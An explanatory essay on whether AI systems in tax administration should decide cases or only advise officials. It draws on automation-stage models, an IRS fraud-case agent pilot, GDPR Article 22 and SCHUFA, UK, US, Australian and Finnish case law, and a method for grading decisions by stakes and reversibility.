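# When AI should make a decision and when it should only advise, with tax decisions as the worked case

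## What separates an AI that decides from one that advises

Tax authorities make a very large number of decisions about individual people and companies, such as whether a return is late, whether to pay a refund, whether to check a figure more closely and how heavy a penalty should be. Computers have done part of this work for decades. Tax authorities now also use artificial intelligence (AI), which mostly means software that finds patterns in data or reads and writes text. Any organisation that adopts AI has to choose, for each kind of decision, whether the system decides or advises a person who decides. Banks, insurers and hospitals face the same choice, but tax is a good place to study it because tax authorities already use both arrangements, sometimes on the same case.

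An AI system decides a case if its output takes effect without a person judging the case first. If a person does judge it first, the system only advises, however sophisticated the software is.

In this test, "the case" means the individual taxpayer's case, so a manager who approved the software last spring has not judged it. "Before" excludes appeals. If a taxpayer receives a penalty notice from software and gets it cancelled four months later, the software still made the original decision. "Takes effect" covers more than the final bill, since a risk score that stops a refund takes effect on the day the money fails to arrive. To "judge" a case, a person has to look at it and be able to reach a different conclusion. An official who clears a queue by pressing "confirm" meets the test only in form. Statutes and courts have their own tests for what counts as a decision, which do not always match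 this one.

Some writers define automated decision-making much more broadly. Nathwani (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, a discussion paper for the Institute for Fiscal Studies in London, counts a decision or process as automated if any part of it runs without human intervention, even if a person reviews the result. That definition covers both a risk score that an officer later weighs and a penalty that no officer ever saw. It suits his purpose of winning legal safeguards for taxpayers in both situations. It is less useful to an organisation deciding how to divide authority, because it does not distinguish between the two arrangements the organisation must choose from.

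### Four modes

In practice the choice is a little finer than decide or advise. Authority over a kind of decision can take four forms.

| Mode | What happens to a case | Tax example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Software decides every case of the kind, and people check samples afterwards | Software charges £100 for a return that missed the deadline |
| Automatic with referral | Software decides the cases that meet set conditions and sends the rest to a person | Software pays a refund when the claim matches the employer's figures, and an official takes the claims that do not match |
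| AI recommends | The system proposes an outcome, and an official decides every case | The system proposes a reduction in a penalty for a taxpayer who owned up, and an officer sets the figure |
| Human decides | An official decides, and AI only finds and organises material | An officer closes an enquiry after a search tool has found the relevant guidance |

The £100 penalty is existing practice in the United Kingdom. The other three rows are illustrations, though they resemble real projects. *AI in Government*, a page from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a Brazilian project that groups similar tax appeals and suggests text to the officers who handle them. As Nathwani understood it, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, was developing a language model in 2024 that would give its officers answers to taxpayers' questions and point them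 to the guidance behind each answer.

In the automatic with referral mode, an AI's role depends on the case rather than the software, because the same program decides on the refunds it pays and advises on the ones it passes on.

### Four stages inside one decision

A yes or no on the test leaves out a good deal, because an official can have the last word on a case even when everything she knows about it came from software. The usual way to describe this comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, because they wanted to give designers an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate, and how far.

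Parasuraman and colleagues split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated independently, to any degree from fully manual to fully automatic.

In a tax office, gathering can mean a clerk typing figures from a paper form or data flowing in from an employer's payroll system. Around 80% of the administrations in the OECD's *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives* receive data directly from taxpayers' business systems (beyond ordinary payroll withholding), and some of it passes between machines with nobody involved. For analysis, HMRC uses Connect, a tool it developed in 2010 with the defence company BAE Systems. Connect cross-checks what taxpayers declare against HMRC's own records and third-party data, and can reveal unnoticed links between people and organisations. Choosing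 can mean an officer making a decision or a computer applying a formula. Carrying out the choice mostly means issuing notices and moving money, which a computer can do however the choice was made.

A decision can be automated to different degrees at each of its four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. The UK late-filing penalty is automatic at all four. When Connect picks out a tax return and an officer then investigates it, the gathering and analysis are nearly automatic and the choice is manual. When an officer works through a box of receipts by hand and then has the computer send the amended bill, only the last stage is automatic.

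The test that separates the two roles applies to one point in this sequence, the step from choosing to acting. Earlier steps can matter as much. According to the abstract of the 2000 paper, automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An officer whose evidence arrives already sorted, for example, has a different job, because she now reads files instead of looking for evidence.

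### The fraud-case agent at the US Internal Revenue Service

One example is a US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) pilot of an AI tool to help staff process potential fraud cases. FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* reports remarks by Jim Clifford, who directs return integrity and compliance services at the IRS. Contestability's research note *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) dates his remarks to 13 November 2026. The tool is "agentic", meaning it carries out a series of steps towards a goal rather than stopping after one answer.

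In the existing process, machine-learning models look for anomalies in tax returns. Returns with anomalies go into what Clifford called "buckets", where a comparison with other data shows whether the risk of identity theft or fraud is high. The new agent would start work once the taxpayer has written back. It would organise the correspondence, read and summarise the pages the taxpayer sent, "build a case" and hand the file to an employee when a decision is due. Clifford said a human would always make the judgements.

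Of the four stages, the employee handles the choice, while software does most of the gathering and analysis, first when models read the return and again when the agent reads the reply. By the test, the agent therefore advises. Its mode depends on what "build a case" means. If the file only puts the taxpayer's papers in order, a human decides and AI organises material. If the file also includes a conclusion, AI recommends. The second reading seems more likely, since people ordinarily build a case *for* something.

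Either way, before the employee opens the file, the agent has decided which of the enclosed pages matter, which sentence in a rambling letter is the taxpayer's actual answer, whether two documents contradict each other, and when the file is complete enough to pass on. Contestability gives an invented example. A woman whose return is on hold explains that she moved in March, and she encloses a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The summary says little more than "address documents provided", and the employee, who has a queue to get through, keeps the hold in place. The employee was free to disagree with the summary, but she couldn't question how it treated a letter she didn't know existed.

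Hurried people skip pages too, and a good summariser may well miss less than a tired clerk, but FedScoop reports no error rate for the summaries, so nobody outside the IRS can compare the two. (Clifford said the agency is "99% accurate" against attempted identity-theft refund fraud, but that figure concerns the existing defences, and Contestability points out that the report does not explain what it measures.) Employees also have a practical reason to rely on the summary. Clifford presented the tool as relief from the limits on how fast staff can work, and much of the time it saves comes from employees reading less, so an employee who reread every page would lose most of that saving. Automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a system's output when other evidence should make them doubt it, is a further reason.

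Contestability lists what FedScoop does not report about the pilot: whether the employee receives the original pages or only the summary, whether the IRS keeps the summary along with its inputs and the version of the tool, whether taxpayers learn that a tool read their reply, and how anyone would notice an omission. It is also unclear whether the tool has been used on a live case. Clifford gave no date for deployment and said the IRS would extend the tool to other areas once tests had proved it. The first gap seems the most important. An employee who can easily open the original pages can use the summary as an index to them, but one who has only the summary must rely on what the tool included, so the tool has in effect determined what the evidence is.

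FedScoop also does not report whether an anomaly flag alone is enough to delay a refund. If it is, the models decide the delay while the agent advises on the outcome, and a statement that humans make the judgements would be true only of the outcome.

### Written rules and learned patterns

The IRS models and the UK penalty software differ in where their behaviour comes from. The UK software is rule-based, which means it applies conditions that people wrote in advance. Nathwani gives a simplified example of the logic: if a taxpayer who has to file for the tax year 2023/24 has not done so by 31 January 2025, impose a fixed £100 penalty and upload a notice. Anyone can read the condition, look at the filing date and check the result.

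A learned system gets its behaviour from patterns in data. The same paper's contrasting example is tax evasion. No programmer could write "if the taxpayer has done X, this is evasion", because too many different things could be X, and most of them are innocent in some other context. Developers instead define the objective and train a model on past returns and other data. People may label the examples first (supervised training), or the model may find groupings in unlabelled data (unsupervised training). The developers then test the model on new data and, if it does well enough, run it on live returns. Its output is based on correlations in the training data, not on an officer's reading of the case. Language models are also learned systems, and the agent at the IRS presumably is too.

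When a taxpayer asks for the reasons behind a decision, an officer using a system built on written rules can point to the condition that applied. Nathwani argues that with an opaque learned model (a "black box"), the officer can only offer an interpretation of why the system may have produced its output. He concludes that the system then replaces the officer as the primary decision-maker, even if the officer reviews the output before it reaches the taxpayer.

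That directly challenges a test based on human review, and it is partly right. An officer who receives a score of 0.87 and has to defend it is explaining someone else's decision. But if she also goes to the bank statements and forms a view from them, she can give her own reasons, even if the model is opaque. Whether review counts as judgement depends on whether the reviewer has evidence other than the output.

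For rule-based software, Nathwani's view differs from the test's result in the opposite direction. He still regards the officer as the primary decision-maker for the automated £100 penalty, because the computer carries out a decision that HMRC has already made and put into code. Under the test, the software has the decision-maker role because no person looks at the case. The difference is mostly about what "decision" refers to. People at HMRC decided the rule, but none of them considered Mrs Smith's case. If her return was late because she was in hospital, nobody there will know until she writes in.

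### Mechanical and discretionary decisions

Whether written rules can determine a decision depends on how much discretion the law leaves. A decision is mechanical if it follows from the facts once they are known, and discretionary if somebody has to weigh factors, so that no fixed rule gives the answer. Discretion here does not include an authority's freedom to settle a dispute or not to pursue a breach. Nathwani classifies HMRC's powers this way, drawing mainly on the Taxes Management Act 1970.

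Checking whether someone has filed a return is mechanical. Opening an enquiry into the return is discretionary, and so is the closure notice at the end of an enquiry, which has to state an officer's opinion on whether the return needs amending. A single provision can cover both kinds of task. Section 9ZB of the Act allows HMRC to correct an obvious slip in a return, such as a sum that does not add up, and also anything an officer "has reason to believe" is wrong in light of other information. Software can check the sum, but the second kind of correction depends on a belief about the facts that the statute requires an officer to hold.

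Penalties for a late personal return show how far a fixed formula can go, and where it stops:

- The taxpayer owes £100 as soon as the deadline has passed.
- After three months HMRC can add £10 a day for up to 90 days.
- After six months a further charge applies, the higher of £300 and 5% of the tax that the return would have shown.
- After twelve months there is another charge of at least £300, with a percentage that depends on whether the taxpayer deliberately withheld information.

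Penalties up to and including the six-month charge can be calculated from a date and an amount of tax. Someone whose return is more than six months late can therefore run up at least £1,300 (£100, plus £900 in daily penalties, plus £300) without anyone judging their individual case. Court and tribunal cases that Nathwani cites describe programs that identify the taxpayers who meet the criteria, calculate the penalty and send the notice. HMRC has to choose whether to charge some of these penalties at all, but it makes that choice once, as an institution, and the formula is then applied to each case. The twelve-month charge also depends on whether the person acted "deliberately", which is a finding about their state of mind, and any reduction for coming forward is a matter of discretion.

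Other penalties involve discretion from the start. When someone has failed to tell HMRC that they owe tax, the officer must reduce the penalty to reflect the quality of any disclosure. When a promoter fails to disclose a tax avoidance scheme, the daily penalty of up to £600 must reflect all relevant considerations, including deterrence, and can rise to £1 million if the usual maximum looks too low. Nathwani also classes the penalty for a company that files late as discretionary, even though set criteria determine whether it is £100, £200, £500 or £1,000. This is because the law has an officer set the amount that is "in his opinion" correct or appropriate.

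Rule-based software cannot exercise discretion of this kind properly. Its programmers would have to list every factor that might matter, every possible outcome and the weight of each factor in each combination. Any factor they left out would have no effect on the decision. Learned systems return an output even for combinations that nobody foresaw, which makes it technically possible to hand discretionary decisions to them, though the output may not be good. Nathwani understood that HMRC might not hold enough data to automate its discretionary penalties with AI. On the information that the IFS committee behind the paper had seen by September 2024, HMRC was not using AI to make purely discretionary decisions. It was using AI mainly to score the risk of returns and repayment claims and to help select cases for investigation. An officer remained the primary decision-maker for the cases that reached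 her. A return that scored low and never reached an officer got no enquiry, and quite possibly nobody had considered opening one.

### What tax authorities report about their own use

The best international figures on tax authorities' use of AI come from the OECD's Forum on Tax Administration, and they show quick growth. According to the OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 authorities, only 9% of those surveyed were using AI in 2016. By 2023 the share was 69%, and another 24% were preparing to use it.

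A separate survey, launched in April 2024, asked tax administrations what they use AI for. Mastroiacovo reports the results in *Techno-efficiency helps the IRS, but must guarantee rights*, an article for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. She writes that 72% of the administrations used AI, 44% used it to help officials make administrative decisions, 41% used it to recommend actions, and none used it for fully automated final decisions. An adviser to the Forum was still presenting the same survey in January 2026. That presentation, *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026), gives 43.6% for helping officials make decisions and 41% for recommending actions.

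The OECD's *Inventory of Tax Technology Initiatives*, the database behind the survey results, gives those two percentages as shares of the administrations that use AI, not of all administrations. If 72% of 54 administrations is 39, then 43.6% of those 39 is 17 and 41% is 16. So roughly three in ten of the Forum's members used AI to support officials' decisions, and about as many used it to recommend action.

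The "none" for final decisions needs more caution, because it rests on Mastroiacovo's report. The OECD's summary of the results confirms that more than 70% of members use AI, and lists fraud detection, risk assessment and virtual assistants as the most common uses, but it doesn't mention final decisions. The OECD did not validate the administrations' self-reported answers, and the survey opened two and a half years before the IRS described its agent. The "support" category also covers more automation than its name suggests. Under assistance with administrative decisions, the OECD includes systems that group and distribute similar cases and let authorities automate routine issues while experts keep the complex ones, so some of this "support" is automatic with referral.

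HMRC is a member of the Forum, and its computers issue penalties that no officer has looked at. "None" can still be true if the respondents didn't count rule-based software as AI, and probably most of them didn't. Nathwani also uses the term only for systems that learn. But usage varies even within the OECD, whose page on AI in government describes tax authorities as experienced in AI "especially for classic rules-based approaches". In that broader sense, the UK penalties alone would make "none" false.

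A tax authority can therefore truthfully say that AI makes no final decisions, even while its software makes a great many. Italy is an example. In the same newspaper article, Mastroiacovo finds it reassuring that AI makes none, but a few paragraphs later she describes how Italy has strengthened its automated checks on returns, payments and credits. The legislature chose to exempt these checks from the usual exchange of arguments with the taxpayer.

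## What the law lets software decide in tax

A tax authority that wants software to decide a kind of case should first check whether the law allows it, because an option that the law forbids needs no further analysis. An automatic decision has to pass two legal checks. The first is whether software has the power to make it. Many tax statutes give functions to "an officer", and it may be unclear whether a computer can perform them. The second is whether the decision complies with data protection law, which restricts the decisions that machines make about individuals. A penalty notice can comply with every rule on personal data and still be unenforceable because nobody with the right authority issued it.

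### Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation

In the European Union, the main restriction is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Such processing includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour.

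In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a dispute about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The court also held that the "right" in the article is a prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. A tax authority therefore can't run a prohibited process on everybody and exempt only the people who complain.

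The article makes an exception if a contract with the person makes the automated decision necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Tax authorities depend almost entirely on the last of these, since a taxpayer has no contract with the tax office and can hardly consent freely when it will tax her anyway. The preamble to the GDPR mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a legislature may authorise such decisions, but the legislature must still pass a law authorising them.

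According to the CJEU, an authorising statute must also require the authority to use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data, keep the risk of error low, secure the data and prevent discrimination. The person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give her own view and challenge the result. The statute can't override the GDPR's general principles, such as the rule that an authority should collect no more data than it needs.

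Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health, religion and trade union membership. A tax return can reveal all three, for example through a claim for disability relief, a donation to a church or a deduction for union fees. An automated decision may use such data only with safeguards in place, and only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Article 22 protects individuals, not companies. An automatic penalty for a sole trader can fall under it, but the same penalty for a limited company normally does not.

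The wording of Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft compromise among the member states' governments appeared to drop the amendment. The governments were still negotiating in May 2026, when the presidency of the Council of the EU circulated a revised text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Anyone planning an automatic process should check the outcome.

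### When a risk score counts as a decision

The credit-score dispute began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the private German credit agency that had given the lender negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

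The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases where the score was low. This weakened SCHUFA's argument, which would have been a good one if a bank employee had really judged OQ's application. The CJEU held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to give the applicant an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

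Nathwani argues on a similar basis that an opaque system replaces the officer who reviews its output. The CJEU's reasoning is narrower because it depends on how much the score influences the outcome, not on whether anyone can explain the model.

Tax authorities also score the risk that a person's return is wrong. Such a score probably counts as profiling, since a computer calculates it without human help and it evaluates the person's reliability or behaviour. Whether it is also a decision under Article 22 depends mainly on what the authority does with it.

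| What follows from the score | Likely position under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| An officer examines the whole return and forms her own view | Probably outside the prohibition, because being selected has little effect in itself and a person judges the case |
| An officer sees little except the score and nearly always follows it | Probably a decision by the software, as in SCHUFA |
| The system holds back a refund until somebody has time to look | Probably a decision by the software, if the sum or the delay matters to the person |
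| The system accepts the return without a check | Acceptance can have legal effects, so a statute should authorise it, though the taxpayer gets what she claimed |

The table extends the judgment by analogy, and a national court might draw the lines elsewhere. One difference is that SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a tax authority usually produces the score and also handles the case. It can explain both, so the gap in protection that worried the court is smaller. The effect on the person is the same, though. An authority can get some idea of where it stands by counting how often officers reach a different result from the one the score suggests. If they almost never do, the score may well be deciding the cases. (They may also have looked properly and agreed with a good score, so the count alone does not settle the matter.)

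In a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën (2024), the Dutch finance ministry, explained that the tax, customs and benefits authorities use automated selection to determine which returns and applications are handled manually. Dutch law lifts the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR for automated decisions made without profiling but keeps it for decisions based on profiling, so much of what the authorities may automate depends on how broadly "profiling" is interpreted.

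The ministry first asked the State's law firm, Pels Rijcken, which thought automated risk selection could probably be automated decision-making under Article 22, though it limited its conclusions to the case before it. The ministry then asked the data protection regulator, which advised that processing quickly counts as "profiling", a label it treats as neutral, and that few things limit what counts as a "decision" (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). The regulator also stressed meaningful human involvement, such as a real manual check of the return. It had not investigated the tax authority's practice and did not find that the authority was breaking the law.

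Ten months later nobody had settled the question. In August 2025 the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, urgently asked the tax authority to submit a plan by 1 December for testing its selection tools against Article 22 and the other requirements (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The tools had by then been choosing returns for years, and the question is much easier to answer before a system goes live.

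### Officers and computers in the United Kingdom

In the UK, most of the litigation about automatic tax decisions has been about whether HMRC had the legal power to make them. Under the Taxes Management Act 1970, a person has to file a return only if an HMRC officer ("an officer of the Board") has given her notice to do so. Without a valid notice, she can't be liable for filing late. Because computers send the notices and calculate the penalties, taxpayers began to ask HMRC to prove that an officer had been involved.

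In *Donaldson*, a case about the £10 daily penalties, the statute required HMRC to "decide" that a penalty should be payable. HMRC's officials had decided in advance to charge everyone whose return was more than three months late, and a computer applied that decision to each case. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2016 that one policy decision could cover all those cases. In *Rogers and Shaw*, a 2019 case about the notice to file, the Upper Tribunal held that the notice did not have to name an officer, but an officer must have authorised it, and HMRC had to prove this if the taxpayer disputed it.

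*Automated decisions*, by the tax information service Ross Martin, recounts how HMRC lost a string of such appeals. In October 2019 the government announced that it would legislate. HMRC's technical note from the same day described the processes as routine tasks for which individual decisions would be "impractical, resource intensive, or simply unnecessary". The resulting law, section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, lets HMRC do anything that an officer can do under tax legislation, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise", with the same effect as if an officer had done it. The section also applies retrospectively, except to taxpayers who had won on the point before 11 March 2020.

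For at least one taxpayer, Peter Marano, the changes did more than "merely clarify legislation", which is how the minister described them to MPs in a debate reproduced in TheyWorkForYou's *HMRC* (2020). Marano had not filed his 2012/13 return on time. In March 2017 HMRC assessed him for £5.7 million, and its self-assessment system automatically added penalties of £574,422. When he demanded proof that an officer had been involved, HMRC produced microfiche records and a screenshot of his account. These showed that the system had issued the notice and the penalties, but not who had authorised it to do so.

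The first tribunal inferred that HMRC's staff must have approved the program, because it thought the alternatives were a hacker or a computer that programmed itself. The Upper Tribunal called this speculation. *Rogers and Shaw* had included evidence of outsourcing, so nobody could assume that the computers belonged to HMRC. Marano would have won under the old law but lost because of section 103. The Court of Appeal's *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) confirmed the result. HMRC now has to show only that the notice came from HMRC.

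It is uncertain how much further section 103 goes. Lady Justice Asplin, who gave the judgment, expressly left open whether it would allow a process with no human involvement. She also recorded that both sides agreed HMRC had no computers that make decisions themselves, and added that section 103 "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". Four years earlier, the law firm Travers Smith's article *Section 103* (2020) had taken the opposite view, describing the Act as legislating retrospectively for HMRC to use AI. The judge's remark is probably not binding, because the appeal did not depend on it and neither side was arguing for AI. But it comes from a senior court, so HMRC would be taking a risk if it relied on section 103 alone to let a machine-learning system impose penalties.

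Powers that depend on somebody's state of mind raise a further difficulty. The examples in section 103 include corrections that can depend on an officer's belief and penalties that depend on her opinion. Nathwani reports doubt about whether a computer can hold a belief or an opinion, and some computer scientists argue that it can only predict and infer. If they are right, a decision made by AI alone under such a power could be challenged.

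One possible answer is that people at HMRC can form the opinion beforehand. They might conclude that the standard £100 is appropriate for every company whose first late return arrives within a certain time, and have software apply that conclusion. The court accepted a similar general decision in *Donaldson*. This works for written rules because the people who approve a rule know what it will do. It doesn't work for a learned system that sets its own amounts, because nobody at HMRC has formed a view on the right penalty for the kind of case it is handling. On this reading, section 103 allows rule-based software to decide, while a learned system may only advise. The reading fits Asplin's remark, but no court has adopted it.

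Nathwani wants Parliament to remove the doubt by passing a statute that expressly permits AI in tax decisions and sets limits on it. He also argues, on democratic grounds, that Parliament should have the chance to debate a system in which AI takes over from officers as the main decision-maker. When MPs debated section 103, the government presented it as confirming how the tax system already worked, and a system led by AI would work differently.

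### The UK's new data protection rules

The UK also had its own version of Article 22 until February 2026, when section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with four new articles. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). The solicitor Emma Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

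Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision comes from profiling. An organisation may generally take such decisions about people, even significant ones, as long as it informs them about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It can do all of this after the decision is made. HMRC can therefore keep charging the £100 penalty automatically, provided a person who objects can reach an official.

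The old approach still applies to sensitive data. A significant decision based even partly on such data may not be solely automated unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision meets a two-part test. For a tax authority, the law must require or authorise the decision, and a substantial public interest must justify using the data. This could matter for appeals against penalties. A taxpayer who explains that she filed late because she was in hospital is supplying health data. Software can charge her the penalty using only the filing date, but if HMRC also wanted software to reject her excuse, it would first have to meet the stricter test.

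The government can partly determine what counts as "meaningful" human involvement by making regulations that specify which kinds of case do or do not have it. The ICO (2026) has consulted on draft guidance. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision making*, the draft interprets "decision" broadly, so a risk score may well be hard to exclude in the UK too.

The 2025 Act treats a decision by the intelligence services as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An official who clears a queue by pressing "confirm" has that opportunity, so her decisions would not count as entirely automated. The general rules, which cover HMRC, instead refer to meaningful involvement, which presumably requires more than the option of not pressing the button.

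The Act also has separate rules for law enforcement, which would cover criminal tax investigations. Under these rules, an authority may leave out the safeguards if, for example, telling the suspect would prejudice the investigation. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even though the suspect is in no position to ask for a review.

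None of these provisions gives HMRC any new power under tax law. An AI system that set penalties could satisfy all four safeguards in the 2025 Act and still lack legal authority if section 103 did not cover it.

### Automatically calculated penalties in the United States

A US tax rule works almost the other way round. Section 6751(b) of the Internal Revenue Code bars the IRS from assessing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the person who first determined it has approved it in writing. Congress added this requirement in 1998 because it was concerned that examiners were threatening penalties to make taxpayers settle. The section exempts some common penalties, such as those for filing or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

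The US Tax Court considered that phrase in *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019). A married couple had claimed a deduction with no basis in law. An IRS program processed the case and produced a notice with a 20% penalty for substantially understating their tax, and no examiner reviewed it. The court held that the penalty did not need a supervisor's approval. Whether an understatement is substantial depends on a comparison of amounts, so the program could calculate the penalty without judging anyone's conduct.

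A negligence penalty proposed by an examiner does not count as automatically calculated, even though the rate is the same 20%, because the examiner has to assess how careful the taxpayer was. Under Treasury regulations from December 2024, an automatic penalty also loses that status if the taxpayer disputes it after receiving the notice and an IRS employee considers the reply before the IRS goes ahead. A supervisor must then approve the penalty.

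So a US penalty can involve two people or none. The exemption makes sense if the concern is that examiners will use penalties as a bargaining chip, since a program that treats every understatement alike can't use them that way. It suits learned systems less well. A model that estimated from a taxpayer's records whether she had been negligent would produce its answer electronically, but a court probably would not call this "calculating" a penalty in the sense of *Walquist*. If an employee adopted the model's suggestion, the employee would be making the determination, and a supervisor would have to sign it.

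### An Australian letter that was not a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerns the more basic question of whether a computer's output is a decision at all. Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large amount of tax and interest. An officer entered details into a template system, which generated a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000 if Pintarich paid by a certain date. The letter described the sum as including interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid. The tax office then told him that the letter had been a mistake, that he still owed interest, and that nobody had decided to waive it.

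A majority of the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The letter looked like it expressed a conclusion, but the officer had never concluded that the interest should be waived, and he had not seen the letter before it went out. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with the way agencies now work, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency sends them.

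The dissent seems better suited to automatic decisions. If a decision needs a mental process, the output of a fully automatic system may not count as one. The authority can then disown the output when it favours the taxpayer, and the taxpayer may have trouble challenging it when it does not. The majority's view is stronger on the facts of the case, because an officer was handling the matter and the template misstated what he meant. A legislature can avoid the problem by providing that a computer's act counts as an official's. Section 103 does this for HMRC by giving automated acts the same effect as an officer's, and various Australian statutes do it for particular kinds of decision. An authority without such a provision should be wary of letting software grant anything.

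### Finland's rule on individual consideration

Finland has gone furthest in writing a general law on automated decisions, which its tax authority had already been making for years. In 2019 the Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises the legality of official action, found that the Tax Administration's automated decisions had no adequate basis in statute. It was also unclear which official was responsible for them. Parliament responded with rules for the whole public sector, which took effect on 1 May 2023 and gave authorities 18 months to make older systems comply.

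The central rule is that software may decide a case only if it needs no case-by-case consideration. An official must take over when something needs investigating or weighing. According to the transport agency Traficom, people define the processing rules in advance, and an authority must assess and document the legality of the process, the data, the quality of the results and the monitoring before it formally decides to deploy the system. Each automated decision must state that it was made automatically. The law both gives authorities the power to automate decisions and serves as the national authorisation that Article 22 of the GDPR requires.

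A learned system would be unlikely to qualify, because the rules have to exist beforehand. Traficom and Finnish Customs state that they use no learning AI for these decisions, and the Tax Administration says its automation relies on precise, predefined rules.

Finnish Customs makes heavy use of the law. It issued about 3.76 million decisions in 2022, before the law took effect, and software made around 3.6 million of them, or 96%. That still left about 160,000 for officials. The limits it sets itself are narrower than the statute:

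- Software decides only if the outcome is what the customer asked for, with small exceptions such as requests to cancel a declaration and declarations that lapse because the customer did nothing.
- If Customs does not accept a declaration, an official hears the customer and decides.
- Software imposes no sanctions.
- Customs sends some suitable cases to officials anyway, based on risk criteria and random checks.

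The statute would allow automatic refusals, as long as the person could ask for a review, but Customs has chosen to make little use of that permission. Its policy on sanctions would not let software issue the UK's £100 late-filing penalty, even though the calculation is mechanical. An authority can therefore prefer to have people make a decision even when it leaves no discretion. A drawback of this approach is that few customers will complain about a claim that the software should have refused, so random checks are one of the few ways to find such errors.

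When a Customs case mixes judgement with routine, an official first assesses whatever needs individual consideration and then releases the case for software to finish. In some corrections, the official sends the customer a proposed decision, and the system confirms it if the customer accepts or doesn't reply in time. If the decision-maker is whoever judges the case first, the official has decided and the software only carries out the result. Since January 2024 Customs may also let software resolve some requests for review, but only in the customer's favour, and officials issue all refusals.

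In *Harmonised high-quality activities*, the Finnish Tax Administration estimated that it would need about 2,000 more full-time employees without automation, at a cost of at least €110 million a year. It was comparing automation with doing everything by hand, and it did not mention what the software costs. The estimate still helps to explain why the authority wanted a secure legal basis for automation. It expected the new law to allow more automation, in car tax, excise duties and taxpayers' claims for adjustment.

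### Questions to ask of a proposed automatic decision

The answers depend on the country, and other laws, such as the EU's AI Act, can add duties. An authority that cannot answer one of these questions should leave the decision with an official until it can.

1. Which provision gives the power to decide, and does it let a computer exercise that power or only an officer?
2. Does the provision call for an opinion, a belief or a finding about someone's conduct? If so, who forms it, and when?
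3. Does the decision have legal or similarly significant effects for an individual? Count the earlier steps too, such as a score that holds back a refund.
4. If an official is involved, what does she see besides the system's output, and how often does she depart from it?
5. If no official is involved, which law permits that, and how can the person reach a human and contest the result?
6. Does the decision use data on health, religion, union membership or another sensitive subject?
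7. Did the legislature have written rules in mind, and would the provision also cover a learned system?
8. Could the authority prove who approved the system, and will it stand by a result that turns out to favour the taxpayer?

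## Grading decisions by stakes and reversibility

The law lets software make many decisions for a tax authority, and some of them do far more damage than others when they go wrong. A mistaken order to a bank can close a shop, whereas someone wrongly given a £100 penalty loses an evening writing a letter. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, wants human oversight to match the risk. Its *Checklist on human intervention* (2026) calls for formal, fail-safe oversight if the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements for the rest.

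To follow that advice, an authority needs a way to measure risk. This section grades each kind of decision from 1 (minor, easily undone) to 4 (severe or hard to undo), based on the harm a wrong decision would do. Error rates matter just as much, but they depend on the software and can change with every new version, whereas wrongly emptying someone's bank account does the same harm whether software or a person decided to do it. The authority should therefore grade the decision before it looks at any accuracy figures.

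### How to assign a grade

1. Describe one decision and one way it could go wrong. "Debt collection" is too broad, because it covers both a reminder letter and a seizure. A temporary step, such as holding back a refund, needs its own grade. Imagine the mistake happening to someone with little money and no adviser.
2. Score the loss, relative to that person's means, and the kind of interest affected.
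3. Score reversibility in four parts.
4. Take the highest of all these scores as the provisional grade.
5. Count the people whom a single flaw could hit before anyone noticed. If there are many, and the authority could not tell from its own records which results were wrong, raise the grade by one, up to 4.

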